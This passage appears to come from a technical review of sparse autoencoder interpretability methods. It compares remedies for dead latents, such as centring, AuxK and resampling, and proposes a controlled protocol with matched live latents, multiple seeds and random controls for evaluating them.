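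| Whitening | — | — | — | Single-latent probing 0.754 → 0.809 |
| Aligned training | — | Higher | Generally better | Spurious correlation removal better on Pythia, mixed on Gemma |
| AuxK | Matryoshka version better than standard AuxK | — | — | — |
| Ghost gradients | — | — | Rescaled version about equal to resampling | — |
| Resampling | — | — | About equal to rescaled ghost gradients | More latents likely to be interpretable than without it |
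| Shrink-and-perturb | — | — | — | — |

Centring has the best evidence, because Simon and colleagues tested it against both known features and known biology. They also scored each latent by how similar its most activating inputs are to one another. On ESM3, centring doubled the number of latents scoring above 0.5. On the vision model DINOv3, almost no latents in the uncentred SAE had a meaningful score.

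The spurious correlation result is weak evidence for aligned training. The test removes the latents for an unwanted cue, such as gender, and measures whether a classifier gets better at recognising profession. Brzozowski and Chung found a consistent improvement on Pythia, but on Gemma standard training was slightly better at up to about 110 active latents. Chanin found that scores on this test can fall as an SAE trains, and recommends against using it. The higher agreement between seeds is better evidence, although Brzozowski and Chung matched each latent to its nearest counterpart, so several latents can share one match.

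No known study compares absorption, the stability of latent sets, or performance against a random control before and after applying any of these remedies. The closest evidence is that Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, but the Matryoshka design is not a remedy for dead latents.

### A protocol for comparing two remedies

A test of whether AuxK or resampling gives more faithful latents on a language model should use centred activations for both sets of SAEs, so that the offset doesn't dominate the comparison.

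1. **Start with artificial data.** An SAE on *SynthSAEBench* trains in 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 processor, so many seeds are affordable. Compare MCC, uniqueness and F1, for all latents and for live latents alone.

2. **Match the number of live latents.** Run short pilots on the language model and count latents on the same 10 million held-out tokens. If AuxK leaves 10% dead and resampling 25%, widths of 13,333 and 16,000 give 12,000 live latents each. The dead share can change with width and training length, so check the final counts too.

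3. **Match sparsity and compute.** Use the same average number of active latents, for example 40, 80 and 160, within the range of 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend. If the cost per token is proportional to width and AuxK adds 10%, the AuxK SAE costs about 8% less per token. It can therefore train on 545 million tokens for every 500 million with resampling, leaving aside the cost of running the language model.

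4. **Repeat the comparison at equal width.** Matching live latents removes the advantage of a remedy that keeps more of them alive. This second comparison shows what that advantage is worth.

5. **Use at least five training seeds for each setting.** When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs with three seeds each, every seed gave a different winner on several tests. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation s, a difference between two averages has to exceed about 2.3s to be reliable with three seeds, but only about 1.5s with five.

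6. **Add two random controls.** One is an SAE with a frozen random decoder, and the other is an ordinary SAE on a copy of the language model with randomised weights. If a control scores about as well as both remedies on a test, that test can't decide between them.

7. **Run several kinds of test.** Measure loss recovered against both zeros and the mean activation, agreement between seeds among live latents, sae-probes with k = 1, RAVEL and the absorption rate. With JumpReLU SAEs, add the adjective test. Leave out spurious correlation removal and the related targeted probe perturbation test, because both can get worse as an SAE improves.

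8. **Follow the revived latents.** Score them separately from latents that never died but fire about as often, checking for near-copies, for counterparts in other seeds and for the rise in error when one sets them to zero.

9. **Fix the decision rule before training.** One reasonable rule is to prefer a remedy only if it improves both the match to known features and the agreement between seeds by more than the seed noise, without a reliable loss on splicing or sae-probes. If the only difference is in the number of dead latents, the cheaper remedy is the better choice.
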